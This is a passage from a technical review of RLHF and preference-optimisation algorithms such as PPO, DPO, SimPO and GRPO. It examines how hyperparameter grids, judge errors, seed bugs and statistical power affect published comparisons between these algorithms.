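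The inclusion argument also applies here, because every algorithm leaves the SFT model almost unchanged when the learning rate is close to zero. DPO could therefore have matched the SFT model's score of about 15%, and a good enough hyperparameter search would have reduced PPO's lead from 22 points to at most about 7. PPO also had some protection from late collapse, because Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They trained DPO on code for only one epoch after seeing it deteriorate.

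The smaller gaps on other tasks are harder to attribute to tuning. On APPS, Xu and colleagues used an iterative form of DPO that learns from the model's own solutions. With the 34-billion-parameter model, it solved 34.2% of introductory problems, compared with 44.4% for PPO. Tuning that only brought DPO up to the SFT model's score would still have left it 6 points behind PPO. On HH, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties, a 12-point margin with a standard error of about 8 points. Varying β from 0.05 to 0.2 made little difference to DPO on HH or APPS, although Pan and colleagues later found that DPO's best β was 0.05 or lower on all four of their models.

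Xu and colleagues also prove a different kind of inclusion. Every policy that PPO can reach by exactly maximising a fitted reward also minimises DPO's loss, but DPO's loss has other minimisers too. In their example, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. The only training pair prefers the first response to the second. PPO's solution always gives the first response. DPO's loss is equally low for a policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time, because that policy also never gives the second response.

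A tuned DPO may still not match PPO. PPO's solution is, by the theorem, among those that minimise DPO's loss, but no DPO hyperparameter controls which of those solutions training reaches. Choi and colleagues' argument applies only if some hyperparameter setting makes one algorithm reproduce the other's behaviour.

### A smaller lead on broader tests

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained TÜLU 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher on every dataset, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, an average of 0.7. They report that this average improvement is statistically significant and that tuning β is important for PPO.

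The differences in individual categories were larger than the average difference and went in both directions. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that lead came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. DPO led on safety by an average of 0.2 points on the other four datasets.

Other choices mattered at least as much as the algorithm. PPO's overall average varied from 61.6 to 62.8 depending on the reward model, a range as wide as PPO's largest lead over DPO. Changing the preference data moved DPO's average from 51.5 to 61.0. Ivison and colleagues therefore rank better data above the choice of algorithm. Their results support a modest advantage for PPO in this setting, but not the large one that Xu and colleagues found on code.

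### The best value of λ is still open

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, reopened the question of λ. Their algorithm, KLQ, predicts the future reward of each possible next token as

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

and trains this prediction with a squared error. Because the formula contains the policy, improving the prediction also changes the policy. The target for the prediction uses λ in much the same way as PPO's advantage does. Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty.

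The experiments comparing KLQ with PPO used Pythia-1B, trained on TL;DR and HH with a library's default settings, which others had already optimised for PPO. The two algorithms earned similar rewards. GPT-4o mini picked KLQ's answers more often than PPO's at every β tested, but each comparison used only 32 prompts, so the individual win rates are very uncertain.

Brown and colleagues also plotted reward during training at several learning rates for both algorithms. The default, $1.4\times10^{-5}$, worked well for both on each dataset, and KLQ seemed slightly less sensitive to the rate. The shared default is therefore less likely to have put KLQ at a serious disadvantage, though the curves were noisy.

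In a separate test, λ = 0.95 was at or near the best value, while higher values sometimes learned faster early in training. Brown and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Ahmadian and colleagues' result. But they varied λ only for KLQ, not for PPO, and the two experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Ahmadian and colleagues, Llama-7B | Brown and colleagues, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
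| Algorithm in the λ test | PPO | KLQ |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ |
| Responses per batch | 2,048 | 192 |
| Updates per batch | 2 | 4 |
| Best λ | 1 | about 0.95 |

The difference in batch size could explain the conflict. Lowering λ increases reliance on the critic, and in Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO with GRPO, the critic helped mainly when batches were small. Comparing λ values at both batch sizes, with the same model and algorithm, would show whether this is right.

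The evidence that PPO can do without clipping is also limited to particular hyperparameters. Ahmadian and colleagues showed it at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with two updates per batch. Xu and colleagues used ten times that rate and split each batch into four updates, so their policy could move much further before collecting new samples, the situation clipping was designed for.

It is also uncertain whether a well-tuned PPO beats a well-tuned DPO. Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both found that PPO performed better, which is reasonable evidence that it can be better, particularly on code. But none of these four studies gave PPO, REINFORCE and DPO equal hyperparameter searches on the same model and data. PPO's rank among the seventeen algorithms in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark also depends on which PPO settings they varied and which values they tried.

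## What a three-value grid covers and misses

Spangher and colleagues tested nearly every algorithm in their benchmark with 27 configurations, so their comparison is more even-handed than most. They also published the winning settings, which lets readers check how well 27 configurations covered each algorithm.

### The benchmark and its grid

All the experiments started from a version of Gemma, Google's open model, with 2 billion parameters. Two of the three tasks used TL;DR summaries, one with rewards from a 2-billion-parameter reward model and the other with rewards from fixed rules that combined ROUGE with a length penalty. The third used Anthropic-HH dialogues and a reward model. On each task, every algorithm had the same starting model and the same rewards. The study took over 3,500 training runs and 30,000 TPU-hours (hours on Google's AI chips), or about nine TPU-hours per run.

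The number of algorithms is seventeen in the abstract, sixteen in the introduction, and eighteen in the win-rate table. An earlier workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, also had sixteen.

Spangher and colleagues ran each algorithm with learning rates of $10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 on the KL penalty in the reward. They chose a third hyperparameter for each algorithm after consulting its developers.

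| Algorithm | Third hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE, path consistency learning (PCL) | Sampling temperature | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 |
| GRPO | Group size | 10, 20, 50 |
| Best-of-n cloning | $n$ | 2, 4, 8 |
| Rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) | Responses rejected per round | 2, 4, 8 |
| DQN, policy iteration | Steps between target updates | 75, 150, 250 |
| DPO | β | 0, 0.1, 0.5 |
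| IPO, direct reward optimisation (DRO) | β | 0, 0.5, 1.0 |
| KTO | Starting value for the KL divergence | 0, 0.5, 1.0 |
| SLiC | Weight of the SFT loss | 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 |
| Exact preference optimisation (EXO) | Weight of an anchor distribution | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Actor-critic | KL term in the value model | Yes, no |
| IQLearn | Regularisation of value estimates | 0.5, 0.9 |
| General preference optimisation (GPO) | β | Not specified |

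Actor-critic and IQLearn had only two values for the third hyperparameter, so they had 18 configurations each. Running seventeen algorithms with 27 configurations on three tasks would take 1,377 runs, so more than half of the 3,500 runs were either repeats or outside this grid.

Testing the same number of configurations for each algorithm doesn't equalize compute either. The GRPO runs used groups of up to 50 completions per prompt, so they trained on far more data than the REINFORCE runs unless they used fewer prompts or steps.

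### Most of the best learning rates were the lowest one tried

Spangher and colleagues list the best settings of 16 algorithms on each of the three tasks. Counting the learning rates in those 48 entries gives:

| Best learning rate | TL;DR, rules | TL;DR, reward model | HH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 8 | 12 | 13 | 33 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
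| $10^{-5}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 33 of the 48 cases, the best learning rate was the lowest in the grid. A best value at the edge of the range is called a boundary optimum, and the usual advice is to widen the range and search again. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, calls a search space suspicious if its best point is close to the boundary, because a better point may lie outside.

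An optimum at the edge of a grid is weak evidence when the grid has only three values per hyperparameter, because two of the three are at an edge. With three hyperparameters, 26 of the 27 configurations are at an edge in at least one. The learning rate results are stronger evidence because the optima cluster at one end. If the learning rate made no difference, about as many optima would have been at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-7}$.

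Spangher and colleagues conclude that small updates help because they keep the model from changing too quickly. That may be true, but the range of learning rates may also have been too high. *Olmo 3* settled on $8\times10^{-8}$ for DPO on its Thinking model, below the whole grid. GRPO, DPO, REINFORCE and REINFORCE with baseline have the four highest average win rates in the benchmark, and all did best on every task at $10^{-7}$, the lowest value in the grid. Each might have done better at $3\times10^{-8}$, and there is no reason to expect equal gains, so the order of the top four could change.

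At the other end, $10^{-5}$ was never the best learning rate, so one of the grid's three values was too high for every algorithm in the list.

The nine entries at $5\times10^{-7}$ fall outside the stated grid. Seven of them come from the task with rule-based rewards, so that task may have had a different grid. The comparison there is still fair if every algorithm was tried with the extra value, but if only some were, those had more chances to find a good learning rate. The entries also suggest that the stated grid was too coarse, since a learning rate between two of its values often performed best when it was available.

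### The KL weight and the other settings

Of the three KL weights, 0.05 was best 17 times, 0.1 was best 16 times and 0.3 was best 15 times, about what chance alone would give. These counts don't support Spangher and colleagues' statement that the best KL weights tend to be at the lower end.

They also propose that a researcher can restrain the policy through small updates or a strong KL penalty, but that using both restrains it too much. If so, the lowest learning rate should go with weaker penalties than the higher learning rates do.

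| Best learning rate | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Higher | 6 | 4 | 5 |

There is no sign of the trade-off here. A simpler explanation for the even split is that at $10^{-7}$ the policy stays so close to the SFT model that the KL penalty is small at all three weights, so which weight wins is a matter of chance.

The KL weight may still matter for some algorithms. Actor-critic and REINFORCE with baseline did best at 0.05 on all three tasks, while DQN and policy iteration did best at 0.3 on all three. If the best weight were random, about two of the 16 algorithms would have the same one on every task, and four did. This is only weak evidence, but an even split overall would also result if some algorithms worked better with a low weight and others with a high one.

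The grid suited the sample counts and target updates better. For GRPO, best-of-n cloning, RSO, DQN and policy iteration, the middle value was best in 10 of 15 cases, the lowest in five and the highest in none. DQN did best with a target update every 75 steps on both TL;DR tasks and every 150 steps on HH, while policy iteration always did best at 150. Best-of-n cloning did best with $n = 4$ on TL;DR and $n = 2$ on HH. GRPO did best with groups of 20 on two tasks and 10 on the other, but the grid didn't include the smaller groups that worked well in other studies.

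The β values for DPO, IPO and DRO are harder to interpret. The best β was zero in seven of their nine entries, including DPO on TL;DR with the reward model. The published DPO loss can't train a model at β = 0, yet DPO's TL;DR model beat the SFT model on 62% or 69% of prompts, depending on the judge. The benchmark's β therefore can't be the published one. Perhaps the KL weight acts as the published β, and this β adds a second penalty. Either way, these β values aren't safe to copy into a standard DPO library.

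### Which differences in the ranking are real

The table lists win rates against the SFT model, as scored by two Gemma models of different sizes. It is sorted by the average of the four scores, which was calculated for this report.

| Algorithm | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 | 67.8 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 | 67.0 |
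| DPO | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 | 66.8 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 62 | 64 | 67 | 63.3 |
| RSO | 58 | 61 | 61 | 66 | 61.5 |
| Best-of-n cloning | 64 | 52 | 68 | 58 | 60.5 |
| IPO | 66 | 48 | 69 | 51 | 58.5 |
| DRO | 58 | 52 | 61 | 58 | 57.3 |
| PPO | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 57.0 |
| KTO | 52 | 56 | 57 | 59 | 56.0 |
| Actor-critic | 53 | 55 | 56 | 59 | 55.8 |
| GPO | 61 | 46 | 64 | 49 | 55.0 |
| IQLearn | 49 | 51 | 52 | 54 | 51.5 |
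| SLiC | 48 | 49 | 48 | 52 | 49.3 |
| EXO | 48 | 43 | 51 | 48 | 47.5 |
| Policy iteration | 45 | 46 | 48 | 49 | 47.0 |
| PCL | 41 | 42 | 45 | 45 | 43.3 |
| DQN | 32 | 36 | 35 | 42 | 36.3 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so two algorithms need to differ by about 7 points on one task to be distinguishable at the usual 5% threshold. This assumes that their scores on shared prompts are correlated as Wang found for other tests. With the smaller judge, seven algorithms are within 6 points of the top on TL;DR, and five are on HH.

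The abstract lists IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n cloning as consistently top-performing, but IPO doesn't fit that description. It tied for first on TL;DR with the smaller judge but scored 48% on HH, slightly worse than the SFT model it started from. Its average over both tasks is only 1.5 points above PPO's, well within the noise. The list omits RSO, although its average is higher than those of IPO and best-of-n cloning.

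IPO's best learning rate on HH was $10^{-6}$, ten times the value that was usually best. Spangher and colleagues picked the best runs by reward and ROUGE, and they warn that some runs received high rewards by collapsing into repetitive output. Their IPO run may have exploited the reward model in a similar way. If so, a search based on win rate would have chosen a different run.

Tuning for reward and ROUGE also makes the bottom of the table hard to interpret. Five algorithms lost to the SFT model on both tasks with the smaller judge. An algorithm that starts from the SFT model can score about 50% by barely training, so a search for the highest win rate wouldn't have ended at PCL's 41%. The results show that these algorithms did badly when tuned for reward and ROUGE, but not that they can't improve the model.

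Errors by the judge add another complication. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between a true win rate $\theta$ and the rate $p$ that an imperfect judge reports:

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Here $q_1$ is the chance that the judge is right when the trained model's answer is better, and $q_0$ is the chance that it is right when the answer is worse. If both are 0.7, in line with the benchmark judge's estimated accuracy, then $p = 0.3 + 0.4\,\theta$, and a true difference of 10 points between two algorithms shrinks to 4.

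Reversing the formula to recover the true win rates gives an impossible result for GRPO. For the larger judge, PPO's 58% on TL;DR would become 70%, REINFORCE with baseline's 69% would become 97.5%, and GRPO's 75% would become 112.5%. Sampling noise could account for some of the excess, but the judge was probably also more accurate on these pairs than on the ones used to measure its accuracy.

The larger judge also gave a higher win rate than the smaller one in 35 of the 36 comparisons and the same rate in the other, with an average difference of about 4 points. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because a more accurate judge should move scores away from 50% in both directions, but DQN and PCL also moved up. The larger judge seems to be biased towards trained models in general. This hardly affects the ranking, but on one task it changes whether IPO and EXO count as better or worse than the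 SFT model.

Judges can also be more accurate for some models than for others, which does affect rankings. Fiedler measured accuracy with $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, this measure was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In such a case, applying the same correction to every model can reverse the order of two models.

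These problems cast less doubt on the larger gaps. REINFORCE with baseline led PPO by 7 to 12 points in all four columns, with the same starting model, data and rewards. This is good evidence that it was the better choice with the settings tried, although chance differences between training runs could explain part of the lead. The limitations Spangher and colleagues list include flawed reward models, a small model and a search that covered only a limited part of the space of possible configurations. They add that concentrating on a single algorithm might produce better results than their broad survey.

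### The PPO settings that the grid left out

As for REINFORCE, PPO's third hyperparameter was the sampling temperature. Sampling divides the model's token scores by the temperature, so at a temperature of 2, a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely. PPO did best at 2.0, the top of the range, on both TL;DR tasks. The grid didn't vary λ, the clipping range, the number of updates per batch or anything about the critic, none of which REINFORCE needs.

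Spangher and colleagues think the simpler algorithms succeed partly because they avoid PPO's heavy regularisation and its trust region, which limits how far each update can go. Actor-critic helps test this explanation because it uses a critic but normally has no clipping. It averaged 55.8%, about the same as PPO's 57.0%, so removing the clipping doesn't seem to have helped. This suggests that the problem lies in the critic or in how the advantages use it.

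REINFORCE with baseline may also have used a critic, since Spangher and colleagues describe its baseline as typically the expected value of the current state. If it did, by the inclusion argument, a PPO search that covered λ = 1 and one update per batch should have closed most of the 10-point gap.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence that the critic's settings can determine whether PPO works. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they trained a model to solve competition mathematics with long chains of reasoning. With the common defaults, which start the critic as a copy of the reward model and set λ to 0.95, performance fell soon after training began and the answers became much shorter.

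Yuan and colleagues traced this to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones, so the critic predicts more reward with each added token, whether or not the token is good. These increases add up, so the earliest tokens get the largest false advantages, which pushes the policy towards short answers. Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on responses from the SFT model, then used λ = 1 for the critic's targets while allowing a lower λ for the policy. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. Summaries are much shorter than chains of reasoning, so the effect on TL;DR would probably be smaller.

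Adkins and colleagues measured which of PPO's hyperparameters were most worth tuning for each simulated robot environment. They varied λ, the entropy weight and separate learning rates for the policy and the critic. λ was the best single hyperparameter to tune, and the best three were λ, the entropy weight and the critic's learning rate. The benchmark's sweep for PPO included none of these three. The order of importance may differ for language models, which receive rewards at the end of a response, whereas the robots receive them throughout an episode.

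### Three values across two factors of ten

Neighbouring learning rates in the benchmark differ by a factor of ten, so if an algorithm's best rate is inside the range, the nearest grid value is at most a factor of 3.2 away. Suppose the score falls with the square of the distance from the best rate, measured in factors of ten. An algorithm that loses 12 points when the rate is off by a factor of ten would then lose up to 3 points on this grid, and 1 point on average. An algorithm with a narrower peak, which loses 40 points when the rate is off by a factor of ten, would lose up to 10 points, and 3.3 on average. A coarse grid therefore favours algorithms with flat peaks. Halving SimPO's learning rate on Llama-3 lowered its chat score by 9 points, so real peaks can be even narrower than in this example.

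If the best learning rate is $10^{-8}$, a factor of ten below the range, the losses are the full 12 and 40 points. Patterson and colleagues add that testing too few values can make an algorithm look sensitive when the real curve is smooth, because the points around the peak are missing.

Adding more hyperparameters makes the coverage much worse. Suppose that a third of the range of each hyperparameter is good enough, that a configuration needs to be in the good third for every hyperparameter that matters, and that the trials are random. With $d$ such hyperparameters, the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds is

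$$1 - \left(1 - 3^{-d}\right)^k$$

| Hyperparameters that matter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in 27 trials | about 100% | 96% | 64% | 28% | 4% |
| Trials needed for a 95% chance | 8 | 26 | 80 | 242 | 2,183 |

DPO as published has two main hyperparameters, the learning rate and β. If PPO has four that matter, the same 27 trials have a 96% chance of finding a good configuration for DPO and a 28% chance for PPO.

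*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that $N$ grid trials over $d$ hyperparameters allow only $N^{1/d}$ values of each, which is about two for 60 trials and six hyperparameters. With 27 trials, it is 1.7. In practice, researchers try three values for a few hyperparameters and leave the others at their defaults, as Spangher and colleagues did. That works if the defaults are good, but searching over the other hyperparameters won't reveal it if they aren't. Google describes such fixed values as caveats on any conclusion, because the result might not hold at other values.

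These calculations are too pessimistic if most hyperparameters hardly matter, and there is good evidence that this is common. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) found that only a few hyperparameters mattered much on most of their image datasets, but these differed between datasets. This is the main argument for random search, which doesn't require knowing in advance which ones matter.

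*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found much the same in simulated control tasks. For one robot-control method with 12 tuned hyperparameters, the three most important in each environment typically accounted for about 75% of the total sensitivity. For another method, the learning rate was the most important overall, but the action horizon mattered more in five environments. The study measured importance by rank correlation, which can miss a hyperparameter whose best value is in the middle of its range, so the first method's other nine hyperparameters may matter more than the 75% figure suggests.

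So tuning three hyperparameters can be enough if they are the right three, but identifying them also takes runs. If four hyperparameters matter for PPO, 242 random trials on each of the three tasks would take about 6,200 TPU-hours at the benchmark's average TPU time per run, a fifth of what Spangher and colleagues used for all their algorithms combined.

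## Comparisons that give every algorithm shared or default settings

A wide enough hyperparameter search for PPO alone could take thousands of TPU-hours, so some researchers don't tune at all. They run each algorithm at its default settings, or all of them at the same settings, and use the compute they save to test more algorithms, seeds or model sizes.

Using shared or default settings can save a lot of compute. Li compared dozens of algorithms and variants in about 240 runs, using about 235 GPU-hours, or roughly $700. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight algorithms and used 651 GPU-days, though their runs were also longer. Many people also use default settings in practice, because they download a library and change nothing. If only the loss differs between two runs, any difference in the results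 seems to come from the loss.

That last argument has a weakness. Using the same dataset or batch size controls for a difference between algorithms, but using β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO does not, because β is on a different scale in each.

### What Li found

Li started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The models generated preference pairs from the GSM8K training problems, while SFT used the dataset's own solutions. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ throughout. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

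| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO was worst at the three smaller sizes and best at 7B. In a separate experiment at 1.5B, Li trained DPO and 19 variants with five seeds each. No variant significantly beat DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

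On MATH, the harder test, five of the 1.5B models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so the scores are too close to rank those five algorithms. Scores on GSM8K spanned 19.3 points, but would span only 8.9 without SimPO's low score.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. That fits these runs, which also left scores on three general tests almost unchanged. But it doesn't hold everywhere, since training on chat data lowered the GSM8K score of Meng and colleagues' SimPO model by about 20 points.

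### A margin of 5 nats per token

Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so SimPO's push falls to half its maximum only when the gap reaches 5 nats per token (γ/β). In the four main settings that Meng and colleagues published, the push halves at gaps between 0.12 and 0.8 nats per token. The table compares Li's setting with the published setting with the largest margin, and gives the push as a share of its value at a gap of zero.

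| Gap in nats per token | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 (Li) | 100% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| β = 2.0, γ = 1.6 (Mistral-Base) | 100% | 78% | 48% | 10% | about 0 |

With a gap of 5 nats, the geometric mean probability of the preferred response's tokens is about 148 times that of the rejected response's tokens. Even if the model gave every preferred token a probability of 1, the mean for the rejected tokens would be about 0.7%.

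This could explain the collapse at 1.5B. The rejected responses came from the model itself, and a wrong solution to a school maths problem shares most of its wording, and often most of its steps, with a right one. At Li's setting, training keeps lowering the probability of these rejected responses at nearly full strength, even for pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The small β also shrinks the gradient, but AdamW mostly cancels this effect.

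This explanation is an inference from the formula, and rerunning SimPO at 1.5B with β = 2 and γ = 1 would test it. The training curves at 0.5B are at least consistent with it. Li describes SimPO's loss as higher and noisier than DPO's, with a flat validation loss. At this setting the loss starts at 0.97 and would still be 0.91 when the gap reached one nat per token.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, trying β values from 0.1 to 20. They chose 20, with a γ/β of 0.8. That β is 200 times the one Li used. It was also the highest value tested, so the best value may be higher still.

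### Whose defaults?

Li writes that the DPO variants used each method's published default hyperparameters, but the SimPO values in the settings table don't match. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Li's γ is just inside that range, but the β is a twentieth of the lowest recommended value. The shared learning rate is also an eighth of the rate ORPO's original paper recommends.

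Li's SimPO values do match the defaults in Hugging Face's TRL training library. Its documentation page *CPO Trainer* lists a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, three epochs, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, all of which Li used. As in the Twinkle library, several losses share one default β, and in the CPO trainer they include SimPO. The documentation for two other libraries, Swift's *RLHF* and PyTorch's *SimPOLoss*, lists different defaults.

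| Library | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Swift | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| torchtune | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Swift also adds an SFT term to the loss unless the user turns it off, so "SimPO at its defaults" means different things in different libraries. Li's result is a useful warning to anyone running SimPO with TRL's values, but it is poor evidence about how SimPO compares with DPO when someone follows the original paper.

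### Was the reversal at 7B an effect of scale?

The 7B models differed from the smaller ones in more than size. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at 7B. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

$r$ is the rank (the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$), and $a$ is a scaling constant. Li used $r = 16$ and $a = 32$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$, $A$ and $B$ together have less than 1% as many numbers as $W$, which saves a lot of memory.

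The same learning rate has a different effect under LoRA, because the optimiser changes $A$ and $B$ instead of $W$. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide from an AI company, says that LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full training, and that people often mistakenly keep the full-training rate. Li lists $10^{-6}$ for both. The 7B models may therefore have been trained much more gently, which would limit the damage from SimPO and could also explain why SFT gained only 0.6 points. The abstract of *Learning Rate Matters*, a study of LoRA, says that researchers often demonstrate the gains of new LoRA variants under fixed or narrowly tuned settings.

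Li replies with a comparison at 3B, where LoRA and full training gave similar results: 18.0% and 18.4% for SFT, 16.0% and 14.4% for DPO, and 6.9% with both methods for SimPO. Li concludes that scale caused the reversal, but acknowledges that only full training at 7B would settle the question, and the available hardware couldn't handle that.

The 3B check is weaker evidence than it appears because its scores mostly measure formatting. The starting model scored 62.9% when answers in any format counted, but only 10.7% when they had to be in the required format. After full training, the any-format scores were between 40.6% and 44.3%, so the models were apparently solving fewer problems even though SFT and DPO raised the strict score. Li's original full-training run for SFT scored 18.04%, exactly the same as the LoRA run, and SimPO's full-training and LoRA scores were also identical. Two exact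 ties in three comparisons are unlikely, so it would be worth checking that the scores came from different models.

The running times suggest another difference between the 3B and 7B runs. Training a 3B model took 12 or 13 minutes, with or without LoRA, while a 7B model took more than five hours. Doubling the parameters shouldn't make training over 25 times slower. Memory-saving settings could explain the gap, but the 7B models may also have trained on much more data.

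Formatting also affects the results at 7B, as Li recognises, and neither the strict nor the any-format score is a clean measure of mathematical ability. With the any-format scorer, DPO scores 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and SFT 80.3%, which moves SimPO from first to fourth. SimPO's strict score is higher than its any-format score, which can happen if the model marks the right answer and then keeps writing, so that the any-format scorer picks up a later number.

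In tuned runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO beat SimPO on GSM8K by 83.0% to 78.9% at 7B and by 87.3% to 85.9% at 14B. These runs started from Qwen's base models and sampled answers at random, so they aren't directly comparable with Li's. Still, Li's advice to prefer SimPO for LoRA training at 7B and above is based on a 2-point lead over DPO in strict-format scoring, at one unusual setting.

### What five seeds could detect

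In the experiment with 19 variants, Li used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each variant needed a p-value below 0.0026 to count as different from DPO. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

Five seeds give about 20% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations at the ordinary threshold and 2% at the corrected one, not the 80% that Li states. Li also equates 0.8 standard deviations with a gain of 1 point, but the DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so a 1-point gain is only 0.44 standard deviations. The table gives the power of a two-sided t-test if the variant's scores vary as much as DPO's.

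| True gain over DPO, in points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power at p < 0.05 | 10% | 23% | 68% | 95% | over 99% |
| Power at p < 0.0026 | 1% | 3% | 17% | 50% | 83% |

If all 19 variants were truly 2 points better than DPO, the expected number of significant improvements in this test would be about 0.5. The absence of significant winners rules out large gains for most variants, but not gains of the size that papers usually report.

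ORPO had the highest average, 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, a gain of 4.1 points (p = 0.013, 95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 7 points). Because ORPO was the best of 19 variants, this estimate is probably too high. If the tests were independent, 19 variants no different from DPO would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value this low. The result is therefore evidence for a gain but not proof, although someone who had planned to compare only ORPO and DPO would have called it significant.

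ORPO includes an SFT loss, and SFT was the best offline method at 1.5B, with 54.4%. DPOP, which also protects the probability of the preferred response, came second among the variants with 53.6%. ORPO's lead may therefore come from SFT on this data, in which case it would be weak evidence about the preference term.

### Seeds that changed nothing

These calculations assume that the five seeds produced five different training runs, but the shuffling bug in Li's code affected preference training as well as SFT. PyTorch's DistributedSampler uses a seed of 0 unless the program passes it another, and Li's code didn't pass one. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds.

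After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the ranking stayed the same. All three GRPO runs scored at least 7.9 points above DPO's best run, so GRPO's lead at these settings is much larger than the variation between seeds. The 7B results can't be compared with seed variation in this way because the repeated SFT, DPO and SimPO runs were identical, so each method's repeats count as one run.

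The bug's effect on the 19 variants is harder to work out. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses, counting DPO, ended with byte-identical values across all five seeds. Because the evaluation always picked the most probable token, identical models should give almost identical scores. Yet the accuracy of each varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Unless the losses and scores come from different runs, it's unclear what the standard deviations measure, and the p-values depend on them.

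DPO's scores varied less after the fix, with a standard deviation of about 0.75 points over three seeds. If every variant had a similar standard deviation, a test with five seeds would easily detect a 4-point gain but would have only about 8% power to detect a 1-point gain.

### Would tuning have changed the null result?

Li thinks tuning alone is unlikely to change the conclusion, because no variant was significantly better even though the top variant, ORPO, had an effect of more than two standard deviations. But an effect that large is evidence against this view, since it means ORPO looked considerably better and the test was too strict, with too few seeds, to confirm it.

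Tuning can change a method's score. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a hyperparameter, β, to ASFT, a method that separately raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Setting β = 1 gives the original formula. On TL;DR summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points over the β = 1 version, which already used its best learning rate.

But their overall conclusion is close to Li's. They found that, after tuning, the methods performed about as well as DPO or worse. This supports using plain DPO better than Li's own test does, because it doesn't depend on one setting per method. It also suggests that SimPO's 11.5-point deficit came from its settings, since tuned SimPO was usually competitive.

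Li avoided tuning because the number of runs multiplies quickly. At 1.5B, though, trying nine configurations of each of the 20 losses, with one seed per configuration, would have taken only about 100 GPU-hours including evaluation, or around $300 at Li's prices.

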